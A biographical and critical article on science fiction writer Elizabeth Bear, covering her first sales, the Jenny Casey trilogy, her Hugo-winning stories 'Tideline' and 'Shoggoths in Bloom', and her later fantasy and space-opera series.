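# Elizabeth Bear: Career of a Hugo-Winning Science Fiction and Fantasy Writer

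## First sales and the Jenny Casey novels, 2003 to 2006

Elizabeth Bear is an American writer of science fiction and fantasy, born Sarah Bear Elizabeth Wishnevsky in Hartford, Connecticut, on 22 September 1971. She first appeared in a major genre magazine in 2003. Her novels *Hammered*, *Scardown* and *Worldwired*, all published in 2005, together tell the story of Jenny Casey, a Canadian war veteran. Bear won the field's award for new writers the same year. Her shorter works "Tideline" and "Shoggoths in Bloom" won Hugo Awards in 2008 and 2009, respectively. Since then she has worked mainly on series, most of them fantasy. She returned to science fiction novels in 2019 with *Ancestral Night*, the first book in the space opera series White Space. The third, *The Folded Sky*, appeared in 2025.

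Four awards matter to Bear's career. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon) vote each year on the Hugo Awards and, on the same ballot, on the Astounding Award for best new writer, which was called the John W. Campbell Award until 2019. The Astounding Award is not a Hugo, and its sponsor, Dell Magazines, decides who is eligible, according to the award's rules page. A small jury chooses the winner of the Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award for the year's best short science fiction. Science Fiction Awards Database's *Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award 2005* lists four judges for that year, including the veteran writers James Gunn and Frederik Pohl. An annual readers' poll run by *Locus*, the trade magazine of science fiction and fantasy, decides the Locus Awards.

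### Into print

Bear wrote poems first because she could not work out how to plot a story. In *Journey with Elizabeth Bear*, an interview with the novelist Alyx Dellamonica, she recalled selling poetry to young-artist venues in about fifth grade, but said her stories still stalled after four pages well into college. She studied English and anthropology at the University of Connecticut but left without a degree. She wrote for the student newspaper, which came out five times a week, and has said that journalism trains a person to produce the words. Locus' *Elizabeth Bear* lists later work as a technical writer, stable hand and reporter, and in various offices.

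In her mid-twenties Bear learned to write narratives, "kind of", and sold a few stories to small markets. She then wrote almost nothing from 1997 to 2001, and towards the end of that period her job took sixty or seventy hours a week.

Bear was living in Las Vegas in the autumn of 2001, when the attacks of 11 September wiped out the city's tourist trade. Her employer put her on half-time and then laid her off. She could find no temporary work, so she started writing to fill the days, as she told Locus (2012). Friends sent her links to the Del Rey Online Writing Workshop, where aspiring writers criticise one another's drafts. By January 2002 she had finished a novel, though in a 2006 interview with Locus she called it "itty-bitty and not very good". In one of the next three years she wrote almost three-quarters of a million words, or about 2,000 a day. Bear rejects the reputation for speed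 that this gave her. On her best day she wrote 7,000 words in twenty hours, and in the busy years she sat at her desk for ten or twelve hours at a time.

The workshop probably counted for as much as the free time. By Bear's own account, she had no way to improve her work in the 1990s, and the group gave her one. She has said she was lucky to land among "driven" people who pushed each other to submit their work, while other groups only cheered. Two members, Karin Lowachee and Charles Coleman Finlay, were finalists for the Campbell Award in 2003, as the online magazine Strange Horizons noted at the time. That is a lot for one circle of beginners in a single year, even allowing for writers' tendency to name the colleagues who succeeded when they look back.

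Bear first appeared in a major magazine with a poem, "e e 'doc' cummings", in the March 2003 issue of *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, which also had a novelette by Finlay. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bear, Elizabeth* starts her career with this work without identifying it as a poem, but the magazine's contents page, Fantasy & Science Fiction's *March 2003* (2003), lists it under "Poems". She also published stories that year, including "Tiger! Tiger!" in *Shadows Over Baker Street*, an anthology that mixes Sherlock Holmes with H. P. Lovecraft's monsters. In 2004 the online magazine *Sci Fiction* ran "This Tragic Glass". Bear had sent her first short story to *Asimov's* while still in high school, but the magazine bought nothing from her until after the Campbell Award. By her count, learning to write fiction took her about thirty years of fairly steady practice.

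### The Jenny Casey trilogy

Bear wrote *Hammered*, *Scardown* and *Worldwired* as a single novel, with breaks. She told *Locus* in 2006 that she planned them as a three-act thriller, with the low point at the end of the second book, and as a deliberate tour of the previous thirty years of science fiction. One thread is cyberpunk, the 1980s style that set stories of hackers, implants and corporate power on rough city streets. Another is military science fiction, and a third concerns the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will eventually outgrow human control or understanding.

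The story is set in 2062, when a fundamentalist Christian government dominates the United States, which has overreached and lost its leading place. In her Strange Horizons review of the whole trilogy, Claire Brialey lists the remaining powers as Canada, PanMalaysia, the Latin American Union and the European Union, all facing an ambitious PanChinese Alliance. Brialey at first took Bear for a Canadian because she found it so unusual for an American novel to give Canada a major role.

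Jenny Casey is nearly fifty when the story starts. She is a former special forces pilot and Master Warrant Officer of French-speaking and Native Canadian descent. Years earlier, after a crash almost killed her, military doctors rebuilt her without her consent as something close to a weapon, with a metal arm and brain implants that speed up her reflexes in combat. She is recovering from addiction to the drugs the army gave its soldiers. She lives in Hartford, Bear's birthplace, where her government cannot find her, and gets by as an investigator.

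The first book, *Hammered*, opens with a gang boss called Razorface bringing Casey a youth who has overdosed on Hammer, an army combat drug. A review titled *Hammered*, on the site Cloggie, calls this as cyberpunk an opening as possible. Casey, Razorface and a disenchanted police officer, Mitch Kozlowski, try to find out who is interfering in their city. Elsewhere, scientists who once built a forbidden kind of artificial intelligence are building it again, this time under official supervision. The earlier work put at least one of them in prison. Young people who excel at a certain computer game are taking tests for a skill that nobody on Earth has needed yet. Frederick Valens, a military scientist whom Casey hates, wants her for a virtual-reality project. These threads turn out to be connected, because the project needs pilots for a starship. The book ends with several of the characters in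 orbit, looking at the Earth and at the ship that is to carry them away from it.

In *Scardown* Casey is back in the Canadian forces as pilot of that ship, the *Montreal*. According to the blurb from the publisher, Penguin Random House, time is short because the Earth can sustain life for only another century. Old enemies have become allies, and the book ends in disaster. According to Romie Stott's *Book Review* in the web magazine *Reflection's Edge*, *Worldwired* opens after an asteroid has hit the Earth and a ship full of alien-made nanomachines has come down after it, with Canada and China close to war. Two alien species have also arrived, and nobody can talk to either. Casey has to testify before the United Nations and deal with the aliens, and the cast now includes a xenobiologist and an ethnolinguist. Bear admitted that the third book was hard to plot because its climax had to top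 the catastrophe in the second.

The artificial intelligence in the story has the personality of Richard Feynman, the American physicist who died in 1988. The *Encyclopedia* describes Feynman as "uploaded" into a machine, which would make the character a copy of his mind. Brialey calls it an AI persona and Stott an AI based on Feynman. Their wording fits the plot better, since the scientists in the book build their AI and have no brain to copy. Feynman is an ally who controls much of what the human characters can hope to do and helps determine which side each character is on. By the third volume, he is working with Casey to reverse the damage to the climate. According to the *Encyclopedia*, he lightens a grim story for a while, but he does not solve the other characters' problems for them. Green Man Review's *Elizabeth Bear’s Hammered, Scardown, and Worldwired* places the trilogy in a tradition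 of technically minded science fiction in which the machinery is essential to the plot but the solutions are still human.

### Reception

Most reviews were favourable, and the complaints were mainly about *Hammered*. Publishers Weekly's 2004 review of *Hammered* called the book an ambitious debut and thought the jagged prose suited the jumps between real and virtual worlds, but warned that readers might get lost in the sometimes chaotic story. It also said that Casey was the only character with a sense of humour. In the February 2005 issue of *Locus*, Russell Letson wrote that the book's ingredients sounded "ungainly-busy" when listed, but that Bear kept them under control.

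Stott was harder on the first volume, finding large sections derivative even though Bear handled the old ideas competently. Its cyborgs, street ronin, gangs, hackers and vehicles steered by thought also appear in the role-playing game *Shadowrun*. Bear's account of a planned tour through the genre answers this only partly at best, because the material is still familiar. The Mumpsimus' *Hammered by Elizabeth Bear* (2005) defended the book better, arguing that Bear starts from clichés and shifts them slightly, so that an attentive reader begins to question them. Valens, for example, looks like the stock villain of the military-industrial complex, dishonest and obsessive, but the reviewer gradually stopped sharing Casey's hatred of him and began to doubt her other judgements too. Brialey, who had read to the end, also saw Valens grow into a whole person with a private life. The Mumpsimus reviewer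 thought the method failed with Casey's sister Barbara, because she is purely evil.

The ending of *Hammered* annoyed this reviewer most. The book stopped with almost nothing resolved, and he was "furious", which he put down to how much it had held his attention until then. The critic Russ Allbery found some resolution there but agreed that it read like the first part of a larger book. It was, and Bear told *Locus* that she had reached "a pause point, not the end of the story". The complaint was fair for anyone who bought the paperback in January 2005 and had to wait until the end of the year for the rest. Brialey advised people to have all three volumes at hand before starting, and the complaint hardly applies to readers who do.

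Brialey praised the characters more than the inventions. She wrote that the implants, space elevators and starships were nothing new, but that the world around them was plausible enough to make them work. She was struck by how many women drive the action, as pilots, heads of corporations, a prime minister and a hired killer, and by how two of the central women are middle-aged. Casey's age serves the plot because she has had time to acquire connections to governments, gangs, police and laboratories, which lets Bear link every strand of a crowded story through her.

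### A date and two awards

Sources give different dates for *Hammered*. The *Encyclopedia* dates it 2004, and Penguin Random House's page for the book gives 28 December 2004, but most other sources give January 2005. Locus' *Notable new SF, Fantasy, and Horror books seen* (2005) explains the difference by listing both the official publication month, January 2005, and the day the magazine saw a copy, 31 December 2004. The book was officially published in January but went on sale in the last days of December. Dates for the second volume differ in the same way, with the publisher giving 28 June 2005 and Locus' annual index giving July. Bear can fairly be credited with publishing three novels in 2005.

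Bear won the Campbell Award at the Worldcon in Glasgow in August 2005. Some award lists credit the win to *Hammered*, but the award goes to a writer, not a book, and the eligibility rule points to earlier work. The organisers of the 2004 Worldcon set out the rule as they understood it in MCFI's *The Rules for the Campbell Award*. A writer's first professional publication in science fiction or fantasy had to fall in the two calendar years before the award, and "professional" meant published and sold for more than a nominal sum. For the 2005 award, that meant 2003 or 2004. Locus' *Hugo and Campbell Awards Nominations* (2005) lists Bear in her "second year of eligibility", which puts her first professional publication in 2003. *Hammered* therefore cannot have been the qualifying work, even if it is dated to December 2004. Her stories from the 1990s cannot have counted as professional sales either,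 or her eligibility would have run out long before 2005.

The ballot does not name the work that qualified her. Today's rules count only fiction. If the same was true then, the poem in *Fantasy & Science Fiction* did not count, and her eligibility must have begun with one of the 2003 stories. The voters' reasons are harder to know, but *Hammered* had been on sale for almost three months when the ballot came out, and it seems likely to have helped her win votes.

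The Locus Award for Best First Novel, announced in Seattle on 17 June 2006, went to all three Jenny Casey novels. Locus (2006) listed the winner as a single entry, "Hammered/Scardown/Worldwired", though later summaries often mention only the first title. The joint entry suits a story that Bear wrote as one novel, but it also meant that readers were comparing a finished trilogy with single volumes. The runner-up, according to Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2006*, was John Scalzi's *Old Man's War*, in which 75-year-olds receive new bodies and fight in space. Like *Hammered*, it was a debut about ageing soldiers in rebuilt bodies, and the two books had reached *Locus* within a week of each other at the turn of 2005.

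Bear has written full-time since 2006. She expected to publish three books that year and attributed the pace to "a deep trunk", her store of unpublished manuscripts. She still had ideas then for two more novels in Casey's world, probably with other characters, but she never published them. The only return to that world she has described is a short story about how Casey met Razorface. In Lightspeed's *Elizabeth Bear*, an interview from around 2011, she explained that Casey had reached a point of closure, and that writing about her again would have meant destroying her life a second time.

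## Two Hugo-winning stories: "Tideline" and "Shoggoths in Bloom"

Bear won her two Hugos for fiction with stories published in *Asimov's Science Fiction*, "Tideline" (June 2007) and "Shoggoths in Bloom" (March 2008). Both are about thinking creatures that were built to fight or labour and whose makers are now gone. Bear's Jenny Casey books had already featured an artificial mind, the Feynman AI, but only as a supporting character.

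### "Tideline"

"Tideline" opens with Chalcedony, the last of the war machines, three-legged and as big as a tank. She is close to scrap, with cracked armour, some melted sensors and one fused leg. Her remote operators are gone, and all the humans in her platoon are dead. She limps along a beach collecting sea glass, moonstone, pewter and bits of pottery, where she meets Belvedere, an orphaned boy.

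Chalcedony makes necklaces from what she finds, as memorials to her dead comrades. She has a diamond-tipped drill for the beads, but she has to learn the craft as she goes, including how to balance shape and colour. Her time is limited because she runs on sunlight, and as winter comes on she can no longer store enough of it to stay awake. Once she stops for good, the salt water will corrode her processor.

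Meanwhile, she raises the boy on stories. She draws from her databases the tales of Roland, King Arthur and Jack Aubrey, the naval captain of Patrick O'Brian's novels. When she runs out of fiction and history, she tells him about her own war.

Her main choice comes when her power is almost gone. She could keep Belvedere beside her until the end, but she sends him away with the necklaces and asks him to pass on the stories that belong to them. He takes them after she calls him Sir Belvedere and tells him it is time he went "on errantry", the wandering of a knight in search of adventure. Bear has been preparing this since his first lessons. The tales of Roland and Arthur, which seemed to be entertainment, have taught him what a quest is. His name is also very close to that of Bedivere, the knight who in Thomas Malory's version survives Arthur's last battle and carries out the dying king's final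 order.

The dead matter so much to Chalcedony because nobody else is left who knew them. The war seems to have left no army to record their names or build a monument, and her own memory will corrode with the rest of her. A string of beads would mean nothing to a stranger without its story, so she needs someone who can travel and tell it. Raising Belvedere is therefore also her way of mourning the platoon, though she seems to realize this only late.

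Bear stays close to Chalcedony's point of view and calls the machine "she" from the first line. The war remains in the background. Chalcedony remembers a skirmish near Seattle, and a few familiar names place the story on a future Earth, but the reader learns little more. Travel by Thought's *Elizabeth Bear's "Tideline"* (2009), a close reading on a book blog, credits the story's success to this narrow focus and calls the result nearly perfect. It also explains that the heroine shares her name with a quartz long used for engraving. One of her beads is a small chalcedony Buddha.

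SFFaudio's *Escape Pod HUGO 2008 NOMINEE* (2008) was more mixed. The reviewer doubted that any of the ideas were new and compared the story with Anne McCaffrey's "The Ship Who Sang", about a woman whose brain runs a spaceship. He still found the story persuasive, and felt "manipulated, but not in an unpleasant way". The charge of manipulation is partly fair. A dying robot who makes jewellery for her dead friends and takes in an orphan is a direct appeal for tears, and Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Tideline (Short Story)* (2019) warned readers to expect some. But Bear is open about this appeal. She begins by noting that Chalcedony "wasn't built for crying", and she gives her heroine practical problems, like a stiff leg and failing power.

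Robotics Through Science Fiction reads the story as a portrait of a good teammate, who protects, teaches and juggles conflicting goals. It contrasts this with the Bolo books, a series about giant intelligent tanks that focuses on weapons and tactics. This reading explains Chalcedony's loyalty well, but it explains less about the necklaces, which serve no military purpose. Travel by Thought explains them better by reading the story as an elegy, with the irony that a battle robot understands better than people do what art can do for grief.

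### "Shoggoths in Bloom"

Bear borrowed her second set of servants, the shoggoths, from H. P. Lovecraft. Lovecraft, who died in 1937, wrote horror stories about ancient beings beside whom humans hardly count, and other writers have added to his invented world ever since. Bobby Derie, in *On Safari in R'lyeh and Carcosa with Gun and Camera*, counts only three appearances or mentions of shoggoths in all of Lovecraft's work. The main one is in *At the Mountains of Madness*, in which explorers find a ruined city in Antarctica. Its builders, the Elder Things, had barrel-shaped bodies and heads like starfish. They made the shoggoths, huge shapeless masses of living jelly, to do their heavy work, and the shoggoths eventually rebelled. Lovecraft sympathizes with the masters. His narrator decides that the Elder Things were "men" after all, while the rebel slaves remain monsters. That sympathy is hard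 to overlook because Lovecraft also held openly racist views.

In "Shoggoths in Bloom," shoggoths are part of Maine's wildlife. SFF Remembrance's *Short Story Review* (2022) notes that Bear's alternate 1938 is mostly the same as the real one, except that people know about shoggoths and study them like other animals. Fishermen call them jellies and put up with them, although they eat the lobsters out of the pots. A full-grown shoggoth is fifteen to twenty feet across and weighs more than eight tons. In late autumn, shoggoths haul themselves onto the rocks, go dormant and put up violet and indigo stalks. People can safely get near them only during this time.

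Paul Harding has come to find out why they do this. He is a Black professor at Wilberforce, a Black college in Ohio, and a veteran of the First World War. His grandfather Nathan, an African-born slave, went to the Civil War in his master's place, deserted, and stayed on with the Union army. Harding hopes to find useful drugs in shoggoth tissue, which would bring him tenure and a research budget. He needs five days to find a fisherman who will take him out. On the rocks he collects hard, glassy beads that have fallen from the stalks. Then a storm forces him to jump into the sea, and the fisherman pulls him out.

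In the tavern afterwards, Harding reads about Kristallnacht, the pogrom of 9 and 10 November 1938, when Nazis burned synagogues, wrecked Jewish shops and rounded up thousands of Jews. (Bear has him read the report around midday on 9 November, before most of the violence actually began.) One man at the bar wants America to do the same. The fisherman, Burt Clay, is horrified, but asks why the Jews did not get out, and Harding asks where they could have gone. The next day Harding says that his country would never let him fight, and Clay suggests the French Foreign Legion.

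Harding also has a scientific puzzle. Shoggoths have no nervous system and do not die of old age. Nobody has seen a dead one or a young one. An animal that does not reproduce should not be able to evolve, yet the fossils suggest that shoggoths have changed over time. Harding notices that the beads bounce off the shoggoth that drops them but sink into its neighbours, and he works out that each shoggoth evolves as an individual. The pages he needs from an old monograph are missing from the local copy. When a transcript arrives, it includes a nursery rhyme with the line "the master comes no more" and a nonsense chorus that sounds like a child's version of the chants in Lovecraft.

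That night a shoggoth swallows Harding at the harbour without harming him, carries him under water and asks him three times for a command. The bead in Harding's hand gives him command of it. The shoggoth then shows him its memories. Its makers engineered the shoggoths as labourers and weapons and let them think only on orders. When ice ended the makers' civilisation, the shoggoths withdrew to the deep sea, where they could talk, explore and build a culture. They come up to bloom to remake themselves, trading information and "control codes" with one another. The shoggoth calls itself free, but mournfully, and says that it has no purpose without a master.

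In a hot bath back at the inn, he realizes that with the shoggoths he could win the coming war before it properly started. He asks himself what right he has to keep his conscience clean at the expense of shopkeepers, mothers and children. He orders the shoggoth to learn to be free and to teach the others, then crushes the bead. The story closes with a telegram in which he resigns from Wilberforce and says he is on his way to France to enlist.

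Bear tells the story in the present tense, entirely from Harding's point of view. Clay, who saved Harding's life, is only "the fisherman" until he introduces himself in the tavern, because Harding has forgotten his name. Harding can see the war coming but, unlike the reader, does not know what it will bring.

Harding's refusal comes from his family history. Inside the shoggoth, he remembers his grandfather's whip-scarred back and shackle-marked wrists. He also compares two Black thinkers. In his view, Booker T. Washington believed in appeasing white people, while W. E. B. Du Bois saw nothing to gain in making oneself "transparent, inoffensive, invisible". Harding has spent the week on his best behaviour among white strangers, hiding his shaking hands, and the see-through shoggoth, which asks only for orders, is an extreme form of the same caution.

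Readers in LibraryThing's *THE DEEP ONES*, an online discussion of the story, liked the link to Du Bois, who had taught at Wilberforce. One thought that Bear showed the town's casual racism without overdoing it, but that Clay might well have needed more than three days to warm to Harding. The pace is brisk, but Clay does not change much. He still tells Harding over their first drink together that he would not want him to marry his sister.

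### Was Harding right?

Anne M. Pillsworth and Ruthanna Emrys, two writers of Lovecraftian fiction, disagreed over the ending of "Shoggoths in Bloom" in their column for Reactor, a science fiction web magazine. They were writing in June 2016, just after a gunman attacked a gay nightclub in Orlando. Emrys was angry at first and asked what right Harding had to decide against aiming shoggoths at Hitler. On reflection she thought he was probably right, because shoggoths are hard to aim, civilians would die, and nobody in 1938 could see how large the killing would be. Pillsworth had fewer doubts. She thought it wrong to use slaves as weapons, even for a righteous cause and even if they want to serve, so a man who hopes to live up to Nathan Harding has to do the shooting himself.

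The text supports Pillsworth's reason better than Emrys's. Bear's shoggoth does what Harding tells it, and he believes he could win the war with it. He also knows something about the danger in Germany, since Clay has read the newspaper and said that the Nazis will kill every one of the Jews. Harding still refuses to use the shoggoth. He enlists to try to take on some of the burden himself, though one middle-aged soldier is a poor substitute for a weapon that might have stopped the war.

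The choice of hero is itself a reply to Lovecraft. Deep Cuts' *Shoggoths in Bloom* (2020) compares Harding to Theotis Nedeau, from Charles R. Saunders's story "Jeroboam Henley's Debt" (1982). Both are college-educated Black men with deep roots in American history, and the essay describes them as protagonists Lovecraft might have written. Harding does research as Lovecraft's scholars do, finding a mutilated book and getting the missing text from Miskatonic University, Lovecraft's invented college. But the shoggoths do not drive him mad, and the news he reads in the paper is worse than anything he finds in his research.

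Bear also removed the shoggoths' rebellion, which is harder to explain. Emrys points out that the obvious reversal would have been to keep Lovecraft's history and side with the slaves. In Bear's version, the shoggoths cannot revolt unless somebody orders them to. "They're born slaves," Harding thinks when he is most tempted, and defenders of American slavery said much the same about people like his grandfather. It is literally true of the shoggoths, because their makers designed them that way. Bear probably means that a servant's consent is worth little if the owner built it in. Even so, the shoggoths owe their chance of freedom to a well-meaning human, and a reader could reasonably prefer Lovecraft's rebels.

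Bear's shoggoths have explored the ocean and built a culture there, so Pillsworth slightly underrates them by comparing them to librarians who copy and store knowledge but never act on it. Still, they have no wish to be without a master, and Bear leaves open whether an order can give them that wish.

### Two kinds of servant

Chalcedony copes with the loss of her makers much better than the shoggoths do. She finds work that no surviving commander has asked for and gets better at it, while the shoggoths still want orders after ages on their own. This is partly because the shoggoths' masters forbade them to think for themselves, whereas Chalcedony's makers gave her large databases and enough independence to develop taste. It is less clear how much of her loyalty is her own choice. Travel by Thought attributes her personality to loss, memory and a maternal instinct as well as her programming.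 This fits her behavior, but an army would also want a war machine to be devoted to its platoon.

Point of view affects what readers can judge in the two stories. "Tideline" presents Chalcedony's wishes about the dead and the boy from her own perspective. In "Shoggoths in Bloom," readers learn the shoggoth's wishes through Harding, who could own it and has strong reasons of his own to hate slavery. "Tideline" ends with Chalcedony, who once took orders, sending a human on a mission, while "Shoggoths in Bloom" ends with Harding giving a single order and destroying his means of giving another. Chalcedony's memories will be lost unless Belvedere carries them away, but the shoggoth is immortal and cannot forget its masters. Bear later wrote about made minds in her White Space novels, which feature thinking ships.

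### The awards and the count of Hugos

"Tideline" won the 2008 Hugo for best short story. *Aaron's Magazine of the Week* (2008) noted that it was Bear's first Hugo nomination and counted fourteen books by her due out by the end of that year. The story shared the 2008 Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award with David Moles's "Finisterra", and the readers of *Asimov's* voted it the magazine's best short story of the year. Travel by Thought dates it to May 2007, but Tangent Online reviewed it in the June issue.

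"Shoggoths in Bloom" won the 2009 Hugo for best novelette, the category for stories of 7,500 to 17,500 words. Both it and "Tideline" were nominated for the Locus Award in their categories, but neither won. Prime Books published the collection *Shoggoths in Bloom* in October 2012, and it won a Locus Award in 2013. According to the review in Strange Horizons, the collection includes police procedurals, urban fantasy, fairy tales, and stories set in both the near and far future.

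Bear has won four Hugos, two for her fiction and two shared with several colleagues for their podcast, SF Squeecast. The podcast won best fancast, the category for fan-made audio and video, in 2012 and 2013. Biographies variously credit her with two, three or four Hugos. Two is correct for her fiction alone, and three was the correct total between the 2012 and 2013 ceremonies. Adding the Astounding Award to the two fiction prizes also gives three, but that award is not a Hugo. The opening of her entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mentions only the Hugo for "Shoggoths in Bloom".

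## Long series in fantasy and space opera, 2006 to 2026

Apart from *Carnival* (2006) and *Undertow* (2007), every novel Bear has published since the Jenny Casey trilogy belongs to a series. The dates in this table also cover novellas and story collections, but the count includes only full-length novels.

| Series | Dates | Novels | Kind of story | Publisher | Co-author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
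| Promethean Age | 2006–2014 | 5 | Magic in modern New York and Shakespeare's England | Roc, then Prime Books | |
| Iskryne | 2007–2015 | 3 | Northern fantasy about warriors bonded to wolves | Tor | Sarah Monette |
| New Amsterdam | 2007–2012 | 0 | Detective stories in an alternate history with magic | Subterranean Press | |
| Edda of Burdens | 2008–2011 | 3 | Norse myth continued into a dying far future | Tor | |
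| Jacob's Ladder | 2008–2011 | 3 | Gothic science fiction aboard a wrecked starship | Bantam Spectra | |
| Eternal Sky | 2010–2014 | 3 | Epic fantasy modelled on Central Asia | Tor, Subterranean Press | |
| Karen Memory | 2015–2025 | 2 | Steampunk Western | Tor, then Sobbing Squonk Press | |
| Lotus Kingdoms | 2017–2022 | 3 | Epic fantasy modelled on South Asia | Tor | |
| White Space | 2019–2025 | 3 | Space opera | Saga Press, Gollancz | |

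The Jenny Casey books and the two stand-alones bring her total to thirty novels, three of them written with Monette. This count is based on the list in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and excludes novellas and linked stories. PopMatters' *Sci-fi/Fantasy Writer Elizabeth Bear on Diversity, Mental Health, and Queers in Space* credited her with 32 novels in October 2020, when the same rule gives 27, so its figure must include shorter books. An author note in Strange Horizons gives the total as "over 30".

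*Interview with Elizabeth Bear (ANCESTRAL NIGHT)* (Thornton, 2020) dates *Ancestral Night* to 2018, but the novel came out in March 2019. The Encyclopedia dates *The Red-Stained Wings* to 2017, the year the first Lotus Kingdoms book came out. This is probably a mistake for 2019.

Most of these books are fantasy. Bear told Locus in 2020 that for a time she could not sell science fiction because the market was "fantasy or nothing", especially for women. She published no science fiction novel between *Grail* in 2011 and *Ancestral Night*, which fits her account. She also wrote for *Shadow Unit*, a web serial about FBI agents and the supernatural that she, Monette and other writers produced from 2007 to 2014.

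Some of Bear's characters started in role-playing games. Muire, in the Edda of Burdens, is a Valkyrie who survived the last battle of Norse myth because she panicked and ran. Bear first played her in a game based on Roger Zelazny's Amber novels. Jenny Casey also started in a cyberpunk game.

### Eternal Sky and Lotus Kingdoms

*Range of Ghosts* (2012), *Shattered Pillars* (2013) and *Steles of the Sky* (2014) take place in a parallel Central Asia. In an interview with Lightspeed from around 2014, Bear said that she wanted to get away from the usual generic Europe. She was also writing for a friend of Indian descent who had wished for more fantasy that reflected her heritage. Bear read widely about the Mongol empires and the Tibetan plateau, but she calls the trilogy historically inspired and does not claim that it is as rigorous as her historical fantasies. Its versions of the Tibetan and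 Mongol empires exist side by side, although the real Tibetan empire came centuries before the Mongol one. Continental Europe stops at about Prague. Rome and the major religions of our world never existed, and the closest equivalent to those religions is the worship of a scholar god in the Caliphate.

Temur, the hero, belongs to a junior branch of the ruling family of the Khaganate, the Mongol counterpart. He wakes on a battlefield after a civil war has wiped out his relatives and decides to become a herdsman. A necromancer interferes with this plan. He leads a minor sect and has little worldly power, so he manipulates people who have it.

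Samarkar, the heroine, is a princess of the setting's counterpart to Tibet who gives up her rank to become a wizard. Bear modelled her early life closely on that of a real Tibetan princess. Wizards in her country study gunpowder, plants, disease and surgery, and must undergo an operation that leaves them unable to have children. They find out whether they have gained any magic only after the operation. Bear came up with this while she and other writers were discussing the old rule that women magicians must stay virgins. They asked what would be the biggest gamble a reasonable person might take. The gamble is better for Samarkar than for most, because a princess who cannot bear heirs is useless as a dynastic pawn, even if she gains no magic.

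The cleverest part of this world is the sky, which changes colour when a traveller crosses from one god's territory into another's. Temur's own sky also reflects the male line of the royal family, so he can look up for news of his relatives. Bear traces the idea to her training in anthropology, which taught her that the truths people grow up thinking sacred are only the habits of their tribe. The skies convey what it is like to be a foreigner better than they make that point, since the local gods here are real and have visible borders. Bear first thought of the skies as a flashy effect, then realised how moving it was when a character came home to the right one. She also draws humour from the gods being real. Hrahima, an eight-foot tiger and a monk, is an atheist who has broken with a god whose existence she cannot deny.

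The web magazine Tor.com called the finished trilogy "the most significant epic fantasy published in the last decade". The site, now called Reactor, belongs to the company that publishes the books, so its praise needs some discounting. Bear had heard some complaints about Bansh, a mare whom the human characters take about 300 pages to recognise as magical. She admits that the horse sometimes gets the characters out of trouble, but says a writer has to prepare for that and does not get it "for free". Her editor, Beth Meacham, who rides, corrected five or six small mistakes in a scene where one of the magical horses gives birth.

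The Lotus Kingdoms trilogy is set further south, in small states modelled on those of the Indian subcontinent. In *The Stone in the Skull*, two messengers from a powerful wizard arrive in the middle of a war between royal cousins. The Dead Man was bodyguard to a caliph who has since lost his throne. The Gage is a brass automaton who works as a mercenary now that his maker is dead. Like the war machine in "Tideline", he was built to fight and has outlived anyone entitled to give him orders.

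The sequel series came more slowly. Bear interrupted it to write *Ancestral Night*, then got stuck on the last volume, *The Origin of Storms*, in May 2020. When she spoke to Thornton that October, the book was half a year overdue and she hoped to finish it by the end of December. It appeared in 2022.

### The White Space novels

Shortly before *Ancestral Night* came out, Bear told Publishers Weekly that the book began when she complained to Simon Spanton, her former editor at the British publisher Gollancz, that nobody was paying her to write big space operas any more. He asked, "Well, what if we paid you to?" Gollancz bought the book in 2014, and Bear planned a broad political novel with many viewpoints. Then Spanton left the company, and after the American election of 2016 she felt she couldn't continue that version. She started again with a single narrator whose memory is unreliable. By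 the time she finished, Ann Leckie's success had made space opera by women fashionable, and the publisher gave the book some marketing.

The series takes its name from the White Drive, an engine that gets around the speed of light by warping space. In Barnes & Noble's *Elizabeth Bear Answers 6 Questions About Her Return to Sci-Fi*, Bear says the drive is based on a theoretical model called the Alcubierre drive, with "handwaving" about where the power comes from. She adds her own idea that a warp bubble can fail, leaving a ship stuck in a fold of space. Salvage crews make a living by getting these ships out.

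Haimey Dz, the narrator of *Ancestral Night*, works in such a crew with the pilot Connla Kurucz and Singer, the mind of their ship. On a routine job they find evidence of a terrible crime and relics of an ancient technology. Pirates come after them, the authorities turn out to be corrupt, and Haimey has to keep the technology away from revolutionaries who want it for a war. The chase runs from the black hole at the galaxy's centre to the galaxy's empty edge, and Haimey argues at length with a libertarian pirate. She also learns that she is not who she thought she was.

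*Machine* (2020) has a new narrator, Dr. Jens, who rescues people from wrecked ships for an enormous hospital in space. She and her crew answer a distress call and find a modern vessel docked to a generation ship, which was built to carry people between the stars over many lifetimes and is now far off course. Thousands of people lie frozen on board. Finding out how they got there leads Jens back to a conspiracy inside her own hospital. Bear borrowed the setting from James White's Sector General stories and wanted to write a space opera without a war. The plot includes a new virus, but she wrote most of the book in 2018 and 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic. Jens lives with chronic pain and uses an exosuit and drugs to do her job, but the story is not about overcoming the pain.

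*The Folded Sky* came out in the United States on 17 June 2025 and in Britain two days later. Bear said in her newsletter issue *New White Space novel coming Summer 2025* (2024) that it took her almost four years. Sunya Song, a historian who restores damaged files, crosses half the galaxy to study the Baomind, an ancient alien intelligence orbiting a dying star. She has to help save it and its data before the star dies. Pirates who consider artificial intelligence an abomination attack the research station. Sunya's wife and teenage children have come to surprise her, and on the way they befriended the former lover who stole her research. Simon & Schuster, which owns Saga, calls the Baomind "moon-sized" on its series page, but Bear makes it the size of a whole stellar system and calls it a matrioshka brain, a computer built in shells around a star to use all its energy.

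The novel is an indirect sequel to *Ancestral Night* and overlaps in time with *Machine*. A human historian travels to rescue what a machine knows, reversing the situation in "Tideline", where a machine needed a human to carry its memories away.

### The Synarche

All three books share a society called the Synarche, which includes hundreds of worlds and many species. Bear created it because other space operas irritated her. She complains that they usually have an empire, a republic or a trading company, or else announce that nobody lacks anything without explaining further. "Government is a technology," she told PopMatters, and she sees no reason to think people have finished improving it. She had already discussed ways of distributing government decision-making in a project for Microsoft.

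The Synarche has no class of politicians. People who enjoy policy simulations run them, much as others play games. AIs work through the details, and some systems exist only to identify the worst possible outcome. The government also collects many people's views and roughly averages them. Everyone gets a basic income and owes a limited amount of public service in return, but people can still get richer. There is no army or police force, and a Judiciary treats people who do harm instead of punishing them. In interviews, Bear is vague about what happens when the simulations, the AIs and the public disagree. She concedes that the system needs far more computing power than anyone had in 2020.

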